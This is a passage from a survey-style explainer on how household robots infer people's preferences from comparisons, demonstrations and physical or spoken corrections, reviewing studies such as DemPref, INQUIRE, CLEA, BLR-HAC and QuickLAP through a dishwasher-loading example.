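Even with the right β and the right options, one action rarely identifies one preference. Suppose someone wants blue objects below and also wants cups above, with equal weight on both. A blue cup earns them one point on either rack, so they handle it just like a person with no preference. The robot can separate the two by watching what happens to a blue plate, which only the first person wants on the bottom rack. (This works only if the robot has the relevant features, and it may not.)

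Other ambiguities are harmless. For example, doubling every weight and halving β changes neither the probabilities nor the person's ranking of the options. Merker and colleagues limit the overall size of the weights, which stops them from growing indefinitely.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify an ambiguity that more observation can't resolve. They model a person as a reward function, *R*, and a planner, *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The robot sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour.

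Someone who moves blue cups to the bottom rack might want them there and act sensibly, or might want them on top and reliably do the opposite of what they want. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every kitchen. The choice model has the same ambiguity, because β = 2 with a weight of 1 gives the same probabilities as β = −2 with a weight of −1. Robots avoid the second interpretation only because their designers assume β is positive.

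Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out one with both the planner and the reward reversed, because the reversal adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Two other explanations are simpler than any realistic one: that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that they want exactly what they do at every moment and never make a mistake. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to describe the person's particular biases. This last step is an informal argument, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. The results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language to measure simplicity.

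They conclude that a robot needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as behaving rationally, which they call normative assumptions. It can't learn these from observation alone. People must make such assumptions too, since they often agree about when somebody has made a mistake.

For chores, it seems safe enough to assume that people tend to put things where they want them, which rules out the reversed explanation. The assumption does less to rule out the explanation that the person never makes mistakes. People sometimes act against their own preferences, so if Ana always leaves her keys on the kitchen table, the robot can't tell from her behaviour whether she likes them there or has a habit she would be glad to break.

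### When the person knows the robot is learning

People can reduce some of this ambiguity by choosing actions that are easy to interpret. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their actions, assuming they act as if no robot were there. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined in 2016, the person gets more reward if the robot understands them, so they have a reason to choose actions that teach it.

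Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot making office supplies. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of either item or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If they think only about their own turn, they make two staples, which are worth 1.02. The robot infers that they strongly prefer staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If they make one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

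They also compared the two kinds of behaviour in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn preferences. A demonstrator who ignored the robot went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there. One who was teaching also visited other good places, and the robot learned more accurately from these demonstrations. The robot learned best when it expected the demonstrator to be fairly reliable but not perfect. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, too many preferences would lead to the same path.

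Computing the best strategy for both players is difficult because the robot has to consider every preference the person might have and how the person would communicate it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reduces the computation exponentially and removes the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the person still teaches, and the robot does better when it interprets their actions as teaching.

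A robot that interprets people's actions as teaching can misread naturalistic behaviour. If Ana puts a cup on the bottom rack while thinking about something else, the robot will look for a reason why she chose that cup and that rack. Most of what people do around the house isn't meant to teach a robot, so the robot has to judge whether someone is teaching it or just doing the dishes.

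## Signals given on request: comparisons, ratings and demonstrations

When a robot asks for feedback, it can treat the response as deliberate teaching. It can show Ana two ways of loading the dishwasher and ask which she prefers, or ask her to guide its arm through the job. But Ana has to stop what she is doing to help, so the robot should ask only if it will learn enough from her response to justify the interruption.

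### How robots learn from each kind of answer

In a comparison, the robot shows a person two or more behaviours, live or on video, and the person picks the best. The robot then updates its estimate of their reward function with the choice model and Bayes' rule, as in the blue cup example. Some systems also accept "about the same" as an answer. Bıyık found that this option made his methods easier to use and let them learn from less data. Without it, someone who doesn't care where a cup goes would have to pick a rack at random.

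A ranking puts several behaviours in order. The usual model treats a ranking of, say, five behaviours as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best of the five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on.

A rating is a score for a single behaviour, and can be as simple as approval or rejection. People don't have to watch several clips before they answer, but learning from ratings assumes that a person's four out of five means the same thing on Friday as on Monday. Bıyık's group combined ratings with comparisons to learn how users of a powered leg exoskeleton wanted it to walk.

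In a demonstration, a person performs the whole task, either by moving the robot's arm by hand or by steering it with a controller. In principle, the robot should treat this as a choice from every path it could have taken, but there are too many paths to list. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, get around this by making slightly distorted copies of the person's path and training a neural network to score the original above the copies. The method assumes that people demonstrate roughly what they want, which isn't always possible. Mehta and Losey describe someone who can't reach the far side of a table. That person's demonstrations will all stop short, although they could still recognise a better path if the robot showed them one.

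### How much one answer can tell the robot

Information theory measures what the robot learns in bits. If the robot asks a question *Q* and receives an answer *c*, the information it can expect to gain about the person's weights, *w*, is

I(*w*; *c* | *Q*) = H(*c* | *Q*) − E[H(*c* | *Q*, *w*)]

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is to the robot now. The second is how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if the robot knew the person's preference. The second term is never negative, so the robot can gain at most H(*c* | *Q*). The entropy of an answer with *n* possible values is at most log₂ *n*, so a choice between two options gives the robot at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

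| Request | Possible answers | Most the answer can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject one behaviour | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choose between two behaviours | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choose the best of three | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Rate one behaviour from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Rank three behaviours | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Rank five behaviours | 120 | 6.9 bits |
| Put ten dishes into ten slots | 3,628,800 | 21.8 bits |

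To single out one arrangement of the ten dishes, a robot would need at least 22 comparisons, even if Ana never made a mistake and every answer ruled out half of the remaining arrangements. She could show it that arrangement by loading the dishwasher once. This example exaggerates the difference between comparisons and demonstrations, because most people would be happy with many of the arrangements, and a robot that reasons about features has fewer possibilities to tell apart.

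But a comparison usually carries less than one bit, because people make mistakes. Suppose it is equally likely that Ana values the first option one point more than the second or one point less. Her answer then carries 0.47 bits if β = 2 and 0.16 bits if β = 1.

Mistakes are a bigger problem for demonstrations, which take skill. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab asked people to use a joystick to steer a robot arm around an obstacle to a black pad. One participant with a lot of robot experience still moved the arm jerkily and didn't quite get it to the pad. The arm has many more joints than a joystick has directions, and the researchers say people struggle with more complex controllers too.

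### Choosing the best question

If a robot can ask only a few questions, it should choose them carefully. In active querying, the robot calculates the expected information gain of each possible question and asks the one with the highest gain.

The blue cup example shows how this works, with the same three equally likely hypotheses (blue objects go below, cups go above, or no preference) and β = 2.

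| Question | Unpredictable now | Still unpredictable if the preference were known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cup: top or bottom rack? | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 bits |
| Blue plate: top or bottom rack? | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 bits |
| Blue cup: left or right of the top rack? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 bits |

The question about the cup's rack is nearly three times as informative as the one about the plate, because two of the hypotheses make opposite predictions about the cup. The question about left and right is useless, since none of the hypotheses involves sides. But a robot that rated questions only by how unpredictable their answers were would rate this one as highly as the question about the cup's rack.

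In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) criticise earlier methods for choosing the questions whose answers the robot was most uncertain about, without considering how easy they would be for the person to answer. Information gain takes this into account, because the second term is large when a person would struggle to choose. *Asking Easy Questions* reports that this approach produced easier questions and faster learning in simulations and a user study. The robot can also use it to determine when further questions would be redundant or too burdensome. Bıyık has since said the approach is ten times as data-efficient as earlier methods, though he is describing his own work.

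Even an easy question can seem pointless to the person answering it. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) warns that people may find informative questions arbitrary and misleading. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains one reason. To learn the most, the robot offers options that it currently estimates to be equally good. As the estimate improves, these options also become about equally good to the person, and in the paper's model they are all mediocre, so the robot could know nearly everything about Ana's preferences and still show her badly loaded dishwashers.

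Their alternative, CMA-ES-IG, builds on an optimisation method that tries variations on its best guess so far and moves towards the ones people rank highly. On its own, that method tends to offer options that look alike. CMA-ES-IG generates many variations, groups similar ones and shows one from the middle of each group, so the options improve over time but stay easy to tell apart.

Fourteen people used CMA-ES-IG and two alternatives to teach a robot arm how to hand them objects and a small tabletop robot how to express emotions with gestures. Each time, they ranked three movements. They rated CMA-ES-IG 5.50 for ease of use on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 4.87 for the optimisation method alone and 5.13 for choosing the most informative questions. Only the difference from the optimisation method was statistically significant. They also thought CMA-ES-IG adapted to them better than either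 alternative. They most often ranked it their favourite, and they liked the method that chose the most informative questions least.

This preference may have come with a small loss of accuracy. In four simulated robot tasks, CMA-ES-IG's estimates of people's preferences scored 0.01 to 0.05 lower than estimates from the most informative questions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. CMA-ES-IG did better in abstract problems with 16 or more features, but the robots in the user study had only four or six. Slightly less informative questions may still be better for a household robot if people keep answering them. This remains uncertain because the user study was short and all its participants were university students.

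### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Demonstrations carry more information and comparisons are more accurate, so a robot could use both. In DemPref, which Stanford AI Lab researchers developed in 2019, the robot gets a rough idea of the reward function from demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons. In each round of the full version, the person ranks two new behaviours and the best one so far, which at the start is their own demonstration. This guarantees that at least one option is reasonable.

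To test DemPref, the researchers had 15 people each train one robot with DemPref and another with demonstrations alone, on the task with the obstacle and the black pad. Both robots then did a slightly different version of the task, and participants overwhelmingly preferred the robot trained with DemPref. One of the robots trained only with demonstrations avoided the obstacle so cautiously that it did not try to reach the pad.

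But participants didn't find DemPref easier to use, despite their trouble with the joystick. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and the robot couldn't prepare questions in advance because each one depended on the last answer. One participant also found the comparison questions hard to understand. Newer methods generate questions much faster. CMA-ES-IG takes a few thousandths of a second.

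A more serious weakness is that DemPref assumes the robot already knows every feature the person cares about. Mehta and Losey tested this assumption with 500 simulated users. The users differed in how much they cared about a robot arm's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above a table. Each gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons.

DemPref did better than Mehta and Losey's own method when the robot was given all three features. But when they removed one feature, DemPref's behaviour got worse as it received more answers, because it had to fit every choice to the two remaining features, even when the user had chosen because of the third. Something similar could happen with Ana's left-handed place setting. If a robot measures only how far each object is from the plate and from the edge of the table, it will attribute her repeated choice of the glass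 on the left to those distances, and more answers will make it more confident in that wrong explanation.

Mehta and Losey's method learns from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons without a list of features. It trains three neural networks to score what the person did or chose above the alternatives, and picks comparisons for which the networks make confident but conflicting predictions. It learned more from these comparisons than from random ones, and it produced better behaviour than DemPref when DemPref's list was missing one feature. It seems the safer choice for personal preferences, since a designer is unlikely to have thought of every feature that matters to one household. However, DemPref learns better when its list includes every feature that matters.

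Combining signals also helped when the total amount of feedback stayed the same. Simulated users who gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons taught the robot better than those who gave six signals of only one or two kinds. In a study with 15 people, each person taught a robot arm one of three tasks, such as keeping a cup close to the table. They gave six pieces of feedback to Mehta and Losey's method and six to each of three alternatives.

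The combined method made smaller errors than two of the alternatives on every task. The third alternative imitates demonstrations directly, and the combined method clearly beat it on only one task. Participants thought the combined method learned better than all three, but they didn't rate it as significantly easier to teach. Each task had only five participants. Two of the alternatives took more than 15 minutes from start to finish, compared with about ten for the combined method, and this difference may have affected how much people liked them.

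### Choosing what kind of help to ask for

DemPref always asks for demonstrations first, which may not suit every situation. Callaghan (2023) notes in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* that most earlier work used only one or two kinds of signal. The system in *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) chooses between four: demonstrations, corrections, comparisons, and approval or rejection. It finds the most informative request of each kind, divides the expected information by the logarithm of the burden that kind of request places on the person, and makes the request with the highest result.

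Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE with simulated teachers on four problems, including landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. When all requests were treated as equally burdensome for the teacher, INQUIRE usually requested one demonstration and then mostly comparisons. In a more abstract problem without demonstrations, it requested 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. On average across the problems, it learned better than DemPref or methods that used only one kind of signal. Its advantage was clearest when every request started from the same situation, because a second demonstration would then be almost identical to the first. This could matter in Ana's home, where the dishwasher and dishes are much the same every evening.

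When Fitzgerald and colleagues added costs, INQUIRE asked for approval or rejection more often. They set the cost at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for approval or rejection. They chose these numbers to illustrate how the system could take effort into account, and did not measure them in real people. INQUIRE uses the logarithm of the cost, so a demonstration, at four times the cost of approval or rejection, is worth requesting if it provides only about 1.9 times as much information, and a tired householder might want a stronger penalty.

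In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) found that types of interaction differ significantly in cognitive load (the mental effort required) and in how usable people find them. They also point out that such factors can affect the quality of the data people provide.

So a request that burdens the person may also get the robot a worse answer. INQUIRE doesn't allow for this, since it assumes that people are equally reliable whatever kind of signal they give (β = 20). Its simulated teachers also always demonstrated the best path they could find, which the joystick users could not do. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative only when people are highly reliable, which suggests that a version of INQUIRE for real kitchens might ask for fewer demonstrations.

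### Asking for reasons

A comparison shows the robot which option someone prefers but not why. If Ana chooses a table with her glass on the left and a blue plate, the robot can't tell whether she chose it for the glass or the plate. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes also asking the person to compare the options feature by feature and say which features mattered.

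The robot assumes that any feature the person didn't mention was irrelevant, so it can swap those features between the two options and expect the same choice. If Ana says she chose because of the glass, the robot can conclude that she would also prefer the glass on the left with a white plate to the glass on the right with a blue one. If only one of six features mattered, a single answer can produce up to 31 additional examples.

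Peng and colleagues asked 36 online participants, in three groups of 12, to compare pictures of mushrooms with features such as colour, shape and smell. Each person answered 30 questions. One group only chose between mushrooms, a second also compared their features, and a third did both and described which features mattered. The third group's answers produced the most accurate reward functions, especially when few features mattered.

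The effort ratings are harder to interpret. People in the second group took longer than those who only chose between mushrooms, and found the work more difficult and frustrating. The third group did not differ significantly from the people who only chose, even though the researchers asked them for a description as well as everything they asked of the second group. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters feels more natural than comparing every feature. But with only 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real increase in effort.

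The participants were also applying scoring rules the researchers had given them, so they knew exactly which features counted. Ana may not know exactly which features matter to her, so she might not think to mention that she likes the spoon close to the plate. The robot would then wrongly conclude that she doesn't care where the spoon goes.

People can also comment on a single behaviour. Bıyık gives the example of telling a robot to cut a dessert into larger slices, which also suggests that the person cares less about the amount of syrup. His group's method learned almost twice as fast from such comments as from comparisons, measured in elapsed time, because people had to watch only one behaviour before responding.

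### Learning from people who are trying things out

Robots can learn the features themselves from people, but this usually involves a proxy task, in which people label examples or answer questions only to produce training data. For example, someone might have to judge which of several movements are most alike before they can start telling the robot what they want. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, argue that people have little motivation to do such work because it doesn't help them achieve their own goals. Their method, CLEA, instead uses what people do while customising a robot for themselves.

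Twenty-five people chose videos, sounds and head movements for a small wheeled robot that helps find objects around a room. The robot used these to signal, for example, that it was searching or had found something. Participants could answer questions by picking the best of three options, or browse up to a hundred at a time and try any that looked interesting on the robot. CLEA treats each option they tried as an exploratory action and learns features that place the options a person tried close together and further from the ones they ignored.

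On average, each participant tried 73 options while browsing and answered 15 questions. Trying an option took about 9 seconds, and answering a question took 27. The exploratory actions were a by-product of browsing that participants were doing anyway, although in a paid study.

To test the features, the researchers asked 42 new people to rank sets of five behaviours. For videos and sounds, a version of CLEA predicted their choices better than the alternatives did. For head movements, CLEA did no better than a neural network with random weights. In a separate test of how quickly a simple reward function could learn each person's preferences, versions of CLEA performed best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

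CLEA reduces the number of questions a robot has to ask by learning which features tend to matter to people. A new user still has to rank or compare behaviours before the robot knows how much each feature matters to them. Dennler and colleagues expect people to explore less once they know what a robot can do, so CLEA may work best in the first few days after Ana buys her robot, when she is curious about it.

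### Whether answers match what people do

Newman objects that ex situ answers may not match what people want during the real task. Researchers could test this by asking people to compare ways of loading a dishwasher, learning a reward function from their answers, and checking whether it predicts how the same people load their own dishwashers. None of the experiments on DemPref, INQUIRE, CLEA, CMA-ES-IG or Mehta and Losey's method did this.

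Some of these studies could not have found a mismatch, because the researchers decided what participants should want. Mehta and Losey told people which task to teach, and Peng and colleagues gave participants scoring rules. The simulated teachers in INQUIRE had fixed reward functions, so their preferences could not change.

The CLEA study came closest. After choosing the robot's signals, participants used the robot, which a researcher controlled, to find objects and could see whether they still liked their choices. The researchers interviewed them afterwards about how they liked to design signals, but left the interviews out of the paper. Dennler and colleagues plausibly argue that proxy tasks don't match people's goals, but their experiments compare ways of learning features and don't test this claim.

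The mismatch is probably smaller if the robot asks at the right moment. A question about Ana's own bowl, while she is standing at her own dishwasher, is nearly as task-aligned as an instruction she gives there. Demonstrations can be poorly aligned even in the right kitchen, because someone who is struggling with a joystick may settle for any path that gets the plate into the rack. (People may also want a robot to do a chore differently from how they would do it themselves.)

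A single comparison is easy, but people in the CLEA study took 27 seconds to choose from three options. At that rate, 22 comparisons would take about ten minutes, for just one chore. Demonstrations by remote control are harder, and even the best-designed requests haven't clearly reduced the effort of teaching. Both DemPref and Mehta and Losey's method produced better robots, but neither made the robots significantly easier to teach.

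Requested signals are not readily available, because they don't exist until the robot asks for them. Since Ana's preferences may change, the robot has to keep asking even after it has learned them.

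## Corrections made during the task

A robot doesn't have to ask Ana for feedback if she steps in when it makes a mistake. She might push its arm down because it is carrying her mug too high, or move a cup that it has put on the wrong rack. She does this to get the job done properly, whether or not the robot learns from it. To avoid repeating the mistake, the robot has to work out from her correction what it did wrong.

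### Pushing the robot's arm

A robot arm that works near people usually gives way like a spring when someone pushes it, then returns to its planned path when they let go. This is safe, but if the robot plans to carry a mug too high, the person has to hold the arm down for the whole trip. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) treat the push as evidence that the robot's reward function is wrong.

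The robot begins with the path that is best under its current weights, *ξ*ᵣ. When Ana pushes, it estimates the path she would have preferred, *ξ*ₕ. Her push moves the arm at only one moment, so the robot bends the rest of the path smoothly to fit:

*ξ*ₕ = *ξ*ᵣ + μ*A*⁻¹*U*ₕ

Here *U*ₕ is the force of the push at the moment it happens and zero at every other moment. *A* determines how the bend spreads along the path, and μ determines how large it is.

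The robot then adds up each feature along both paths and changes its weights by the difference between the totals:

*w*′ = *w* + α(*Φ*(*ξ*ₕ) − *Φ*(*ξ*ᵣ))

*Φ* stands for the feature totals, *w*′ for the new weights, and α for how far one push can move them. Suppose the feature "closeness to the table" totals 4 on the planned path and 9 on the bent one. If α = 0.1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.1 × (9 − 4) = 0.5. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights and continues the task.

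Changing the weights, rather than just the path, also affects parts of the task that Ana hasn't corrected. If she lowers the arm over one table, the robot will also carry the mug lower over the next.

The update rule comes from a version of the choice model in which people push towards paths they like but prefer to avoid effort. Bajcsy and colleagues simplify the calculation to run in real time, which removes the effort term. The robot also learns nothing when nobody pushes, because the two paths are then identical and the weights stay the same. In the blue cup example, leaving the cup alone was weak evidence that the person liked where it was. A robot that ignores this evidence learns more slowly, but it doesn't treat inattention as approval.

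Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, tested the method on a real arm. The robot carried a cup in three tasks. At first it let the cup tilt in one, held it too high above the table in another and passed it over a laptop in the third. Participants corrected both the learning robot and an ordinary one that gave way when pushed and then returned to its path. They pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time, and it kept closer to the desired behaviour. On seven-point scales, they gave it 5.1 for understanding how they wanted the task done, compared with 1.7 for the ordinary robot. But they didn't find it more predictable, and one person said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

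The researchers chose the desired paths and showed them to the participants. They also gave the robot the one feature it needed to learn about in each task. The study therefore shows that a few pushes can set a weight when the robot already knows what feature they concern, which it often won't in a home.

### What a push changes by accident

It is hard to push an arm with seven joints in exactly the intended way. If Ana pushes the arm down, she may also tilt the cup, and the update rule treats both changes as deliberate.

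Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, try a simple remedy by updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. In one simulation, a clumsy person tended to pull the arm towards themselves while lowering it. They had to correct the robot at 5.24 moments on average when it updated every weight, but at only 3.56 when it updated one at a time. The two versions did equally well when the simulated person pushed perfectly.

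Twelve people then tried both versions on a real arm. When the robot had both the height and the angle of the cup wrong, it learned more accurate weights with the version that updated one weight at a time. When only the height was wrong, that version did better on the angle, which people had not meant to change, but worse on the height. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. The researchers had told them how each version learned, which may have influenced their answers. Participants did not push less hard or for less time with it.

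Updating one weight at a time also assumes that people correct one thing at a time. If Ana lowers the cup and straightens it in a single movement, the robot will learn from only half of what she meant. She may also need several pushes to express one preference, such as lifting the arm over a vase and then lowering it on the other side. A robot that treats these as separate events might infer that she had changed her mind about height. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that corrections are often connected, and that a robot loses information by learning from each one independently.

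### Moving an object the robot has misplaced

In chores such as loading a dishwasher, an object's final position often matters more than the path it takes. In *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024) describe BLR-HAC, a method that learns from people moving objects the robot has misplaced. In their version of the task, the person picks an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person moves it if the location is wrong. The person and robot repeat this until every object has a place.

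BLR-HAC uses a large neural network to give a small linear model a good starting point for learning from these corrections. The large network, trained on many users, can make good first guesses, but retraining it takes so much computing that the robot might have to stand idle while Ana waits. The small model can update almost instantly, but without earlier training it has no information about people's preferences.

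Before the robot works with anyone, the researchers simulate users. Each one has a grid that gives a value for each object in each location, like the grid Ana could have filled in by hand. The training set contains 1,000 of these preferences, drawn from four groups of similar ones.

The researchers then train a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on simulated sessions with these users. It takes the recent history of which objects a user picked and where those objects ended up, and estimates the user's whole grid. A final linear layer looks up the object the user has just picked in that grid and selects the location with the highest value. Training adjusts the network until its choices match the users'.

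When the robot works with a new person, it starts from the network's estimate of the grid. It then updates only the grid, which takes very little computing:

*g*′ = *g* + α(*E*(object, corrected location) − *E*(object, robot's location))

Here *g* is the current grid, *g*′ is the new one, and *E* is a grid with a 1 for that object in that location and 0 everywhere else. This is the same rule as for pushes, but it compares placements instead of paths. Suppose the grid gives a blue cup 0.4 on the top rack and 0.3 on the bottom. The robot puts the cup on the top rack, and Ana moves it to the bottom. If α = 0.1, the values become 0.3 and 0.4, so the robot will choose the bottom rack next time. If she leaves the cup where it is, the grid doesn't change.

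Newman tested this in three simulated environments. The small one had five objects and five locations, the medium one had ten of each, and the large one had 25 of each. The table shows how often each model chose the right location for new simulated users before it made any updates for them.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that estimates a grid (used in BLR-HAC) | 77.1% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
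| Transformer that chooses the location directly | 72.9% | 60.3% | 16.0% |
| Linear model that estimates a grid | 66.5% | 51.8% | 28.9% |
| Linear model that chooses the location directly | 41.3% | 21.5% | 9.6% |

Estimating a grid helped both types of model and more than doubled their accuracy in the large environment. But even with the best model, a user would still have to move about 15 of the 25 objects.

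Newman then let the models learn from corrections over 20 rounds of the task. He compared BLR-HAC with a linear model that started from scratch and a transformer that retrained all its parameters between rounds. BLR-HAC did about as well as the transformer. The linear model started well behind, and in the larger environments it still hadn't caught up after 20 rounds. In the large environment, updating BLR-HAC took 1,250 arithmetic operations, compared with about 400 million for the transformer.

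In another test, the simulated users switched to a different random preference after ten rounds without telling the robot. Every model became less accurate, but BLR-HAC's accuracy fell least. It recovered about as well as the transformer in the small and medium environments, but more slowly in the large one. Newman suggests the transformer could make better use of the larger amount of data there. The slower recovery matters because a real dishwasher is closer in size to the large environment than to the small one.

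All the people in these experiments were simulated, and they corrected every mistake immediately and always chose the right location. Ana, however, might ignore a misplaced fork, or rearrange half the rack after dinner. The simulated users also had preferences in exactly the form that BLR-HAC learns. A grid can't express every preference, as in the example of Ana's bowl and plate, and it can't represent a wish to load large dishes first. Newman says that studies with real people should come next. The results so far show that the method is fast and can adapt to users who fit its assumptions.

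### What the robot learns about other objects

In these tests, BLR-HAC represented each object by an identity number. When a user moved a blue cup, the update changed only that cup's values. To learn from one correction that all blue objects go on the bottom, as in Newman's illustration, the robot has to represent the object's colour.

A robot can instead describe objects by qualities such as colour, material and shape, and learn a value for each quality in each location. This can also make the grid smaller, because five materials and ten shapes can describe 50 kinds of object with only 15 rows of values.

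Suppose Ana wants blue things on the bottom rack and everything else on top. The robot starts with no preference between the racks, puts a blue cup on top, and she moves it down. The robot can't tell from this correction whether she moved it because it was blue or because it was a cup, so it adjusts its values for both. It then puts a red cup on the bottom, and she moves it up. The table shows how much more the robot values the bottom rack than the top one for each quality, with α = 0.1.

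| After | Blue | Red | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana moves the blue cup down | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Ana moves the red cup up | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The two corrections cancel out for cups, so only the effect of colour remains. The robot will now put a blue plate on the bottom rack and a red one on top, although it has never handled a plate. A robot that knows objects only by identity would have learned only where those two cups go. After the first correction, though, the robot that uses qualities generalised too far and made a new mistake with the red cup.

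Newman compared the two representations using simulated preferences. He began with eight preferences that closely followed the objects' qualities, then mixed in random values to make others that followed the qualities less closely or not at all. When preferences followed the qualities, the robot that used qualities learned slightly faster and also did well with objects it hadn't seen in training. As preferences became more random, it did worse than the robot that used identities, even with familiar objects.

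If Ana takes a wedding crystal glass out of the dishwasher, a robot that uses qualities may start keeping all glass out, including the cheap tumblers. She would then have to put the tumblers back in, which might make the robot less careful with the crystal. A robot could store values for qualities and separate values for objects that are exceptions, but Newman's experiment tested each method only on its own.

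### When the robot lacks the right feature

People sometimes correct a robot for a reason that its features don't capture. Suppose a robot measures only its height above the table and its distance from Ana. She pulls the arm towards her to keep a full mug away from her laptop. The robot has no feature for the laptop, so it infers that she likes mugs to pass close to her, and it may carry them close to her in every room.

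Bobu (2023), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, argues that designers can't list every feature in advance, because what matters varies between people, environments and tasks. Instead, the robot can estimate how well its features explain what the person did. If it can find feature weights that make the person's push look like a sensible choice, it can be confident and learn from the push. If no weights do, it can lower the rationality parameter, β, for that push and leave its weights almost unchanged.

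For example, suppose Ana pushes the arm sideways to avoid the laptop, and the arm's height and distance from her stay about the same. It would make no sense for her to push the arm if that changed nothing she cared about, so the robot has reason to suspect that it is missing a feature.

The check would not catch her first push, though, because a preference for nearby mugs explains it. A missing feature is hardest to detect when it changes along with one the robot already has. A clumsy push can also look like a push made for an unknown reason. The robot could reasonably suspect a missing feature if Ana kept pushing in the same direction at the same spot, since clumsy pushes should vary more.

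A robot that detects the problem still doesn't know which feature it needs. Bobu proposes that people teach robots the missing features directly, using types of input designed for teaching them. This could fix the cause of the mistake, but Ana would have to stop and teach, so the robot would lose one of the main advantages of learning from corrections. Mehta and Losey's method doesn't need a list of features, though their tests with DemPref showed that a good list helps when one is available.

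### Explaining a correction aloud

People often talk while they correct someone, and a few words can make it clear what a push is for. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines physical corrections with speech. Its main example is a semi-autonomous car approaching roadworks. A driver who nudges the steering wheel might want to avoid the cones, change lanes or stay close to a puddle. If the driver also says "Stay far from the cones!", the car can infer that the nudge was meant to avoid them.

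QuickLAP makes two calls to a language model. The first call identifies which features the remark is about. The second suggests how much each of their weights should change, and gives a confidence score for each suggestion. QuickLAP then combines the push and the words in one update for each feature *i*:

*w*ᵢ′ = *w*ᵢ + [σᵢ² / (Λᵢσᵢ² + 1)] · Δ*Φ*ᵢ + [1 / (Λᵢσᵢ² + 1)] · *m*ᵢ

Δ*Φ*ᵢ is how much the push changed the feature, and *m*ᵢ is the weight change the language model suggests. σᵢ² is smaller when the language model is more confident. Λᵢ is small for features the remark is about and large for the rest, which keeps their weights from changing much.

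Suppose Λ = 1 for the distance to the cones. If the remark is clear and σ² = 0.1, QuickLAP multiplies the suggestion from the words by 0.91 and the change from the push by 0.09. If the remark is vague and σ² = 10, the two weights swap. For a feature that the remark isn't about, with Λ = 100 and σ² = 10, QuickLAP multiplies the change from the push by only 0.01. The robot therefore no longer has to assume that the person meant the feature that changed most.

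The push can also give the robot some information about how much a feature matters. FLEX, the system that uses language to edit a robot's features, couldn't learn this from words alone.

In a simulated road scene with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with pushes alone and 0.08 with QuickLAP. The improvement was much smaller with real people, fifteen non-experts who used a steering wheel and their voices to teach a simulated car. Their error was 0.58 with pushes alone, 0.57 with a version that updated the weights only from language, and 0.46 with QuickLAP. Participants preferred QuickLAP to both alternatives and found it more understandable and collaborative than pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use.

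One reason for the gap is that the simulated remarks corresponded closely to the car's features, whereas real people's remarks, such as "move to the right lane", did not. One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it, and another said "coin" instead of "cone". QuickLAP coped with both because it could weigh the words against the steering. However, the researchers had shown participants how the car should drive, so the study didn't test whether people could convey their own preferences.

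QuickLAP was also slow. Recording a remark, transcribing it and calling the language model twice took about three to six seconds, although Abi Nader and colleagues say they could reduce this to less than a second. A delay of a few seconds might not matter when a robot is deciding where to put the next plate, but it would matter when the robot is about to knock over a vase.

### Who receives the correction

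Companies may use remote operators to help household robots, in which case Ana would be explaining her correction to another person. *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026) studied whether this changes what people say. Twelve participants corrected a robot arm that was packing an object next to two others. In one condition, they talked to a human expert who steered the arm remotely. In the other, they gave a single spoken instruction to a voice agent, which used fixed rules to turn keywords into a location.

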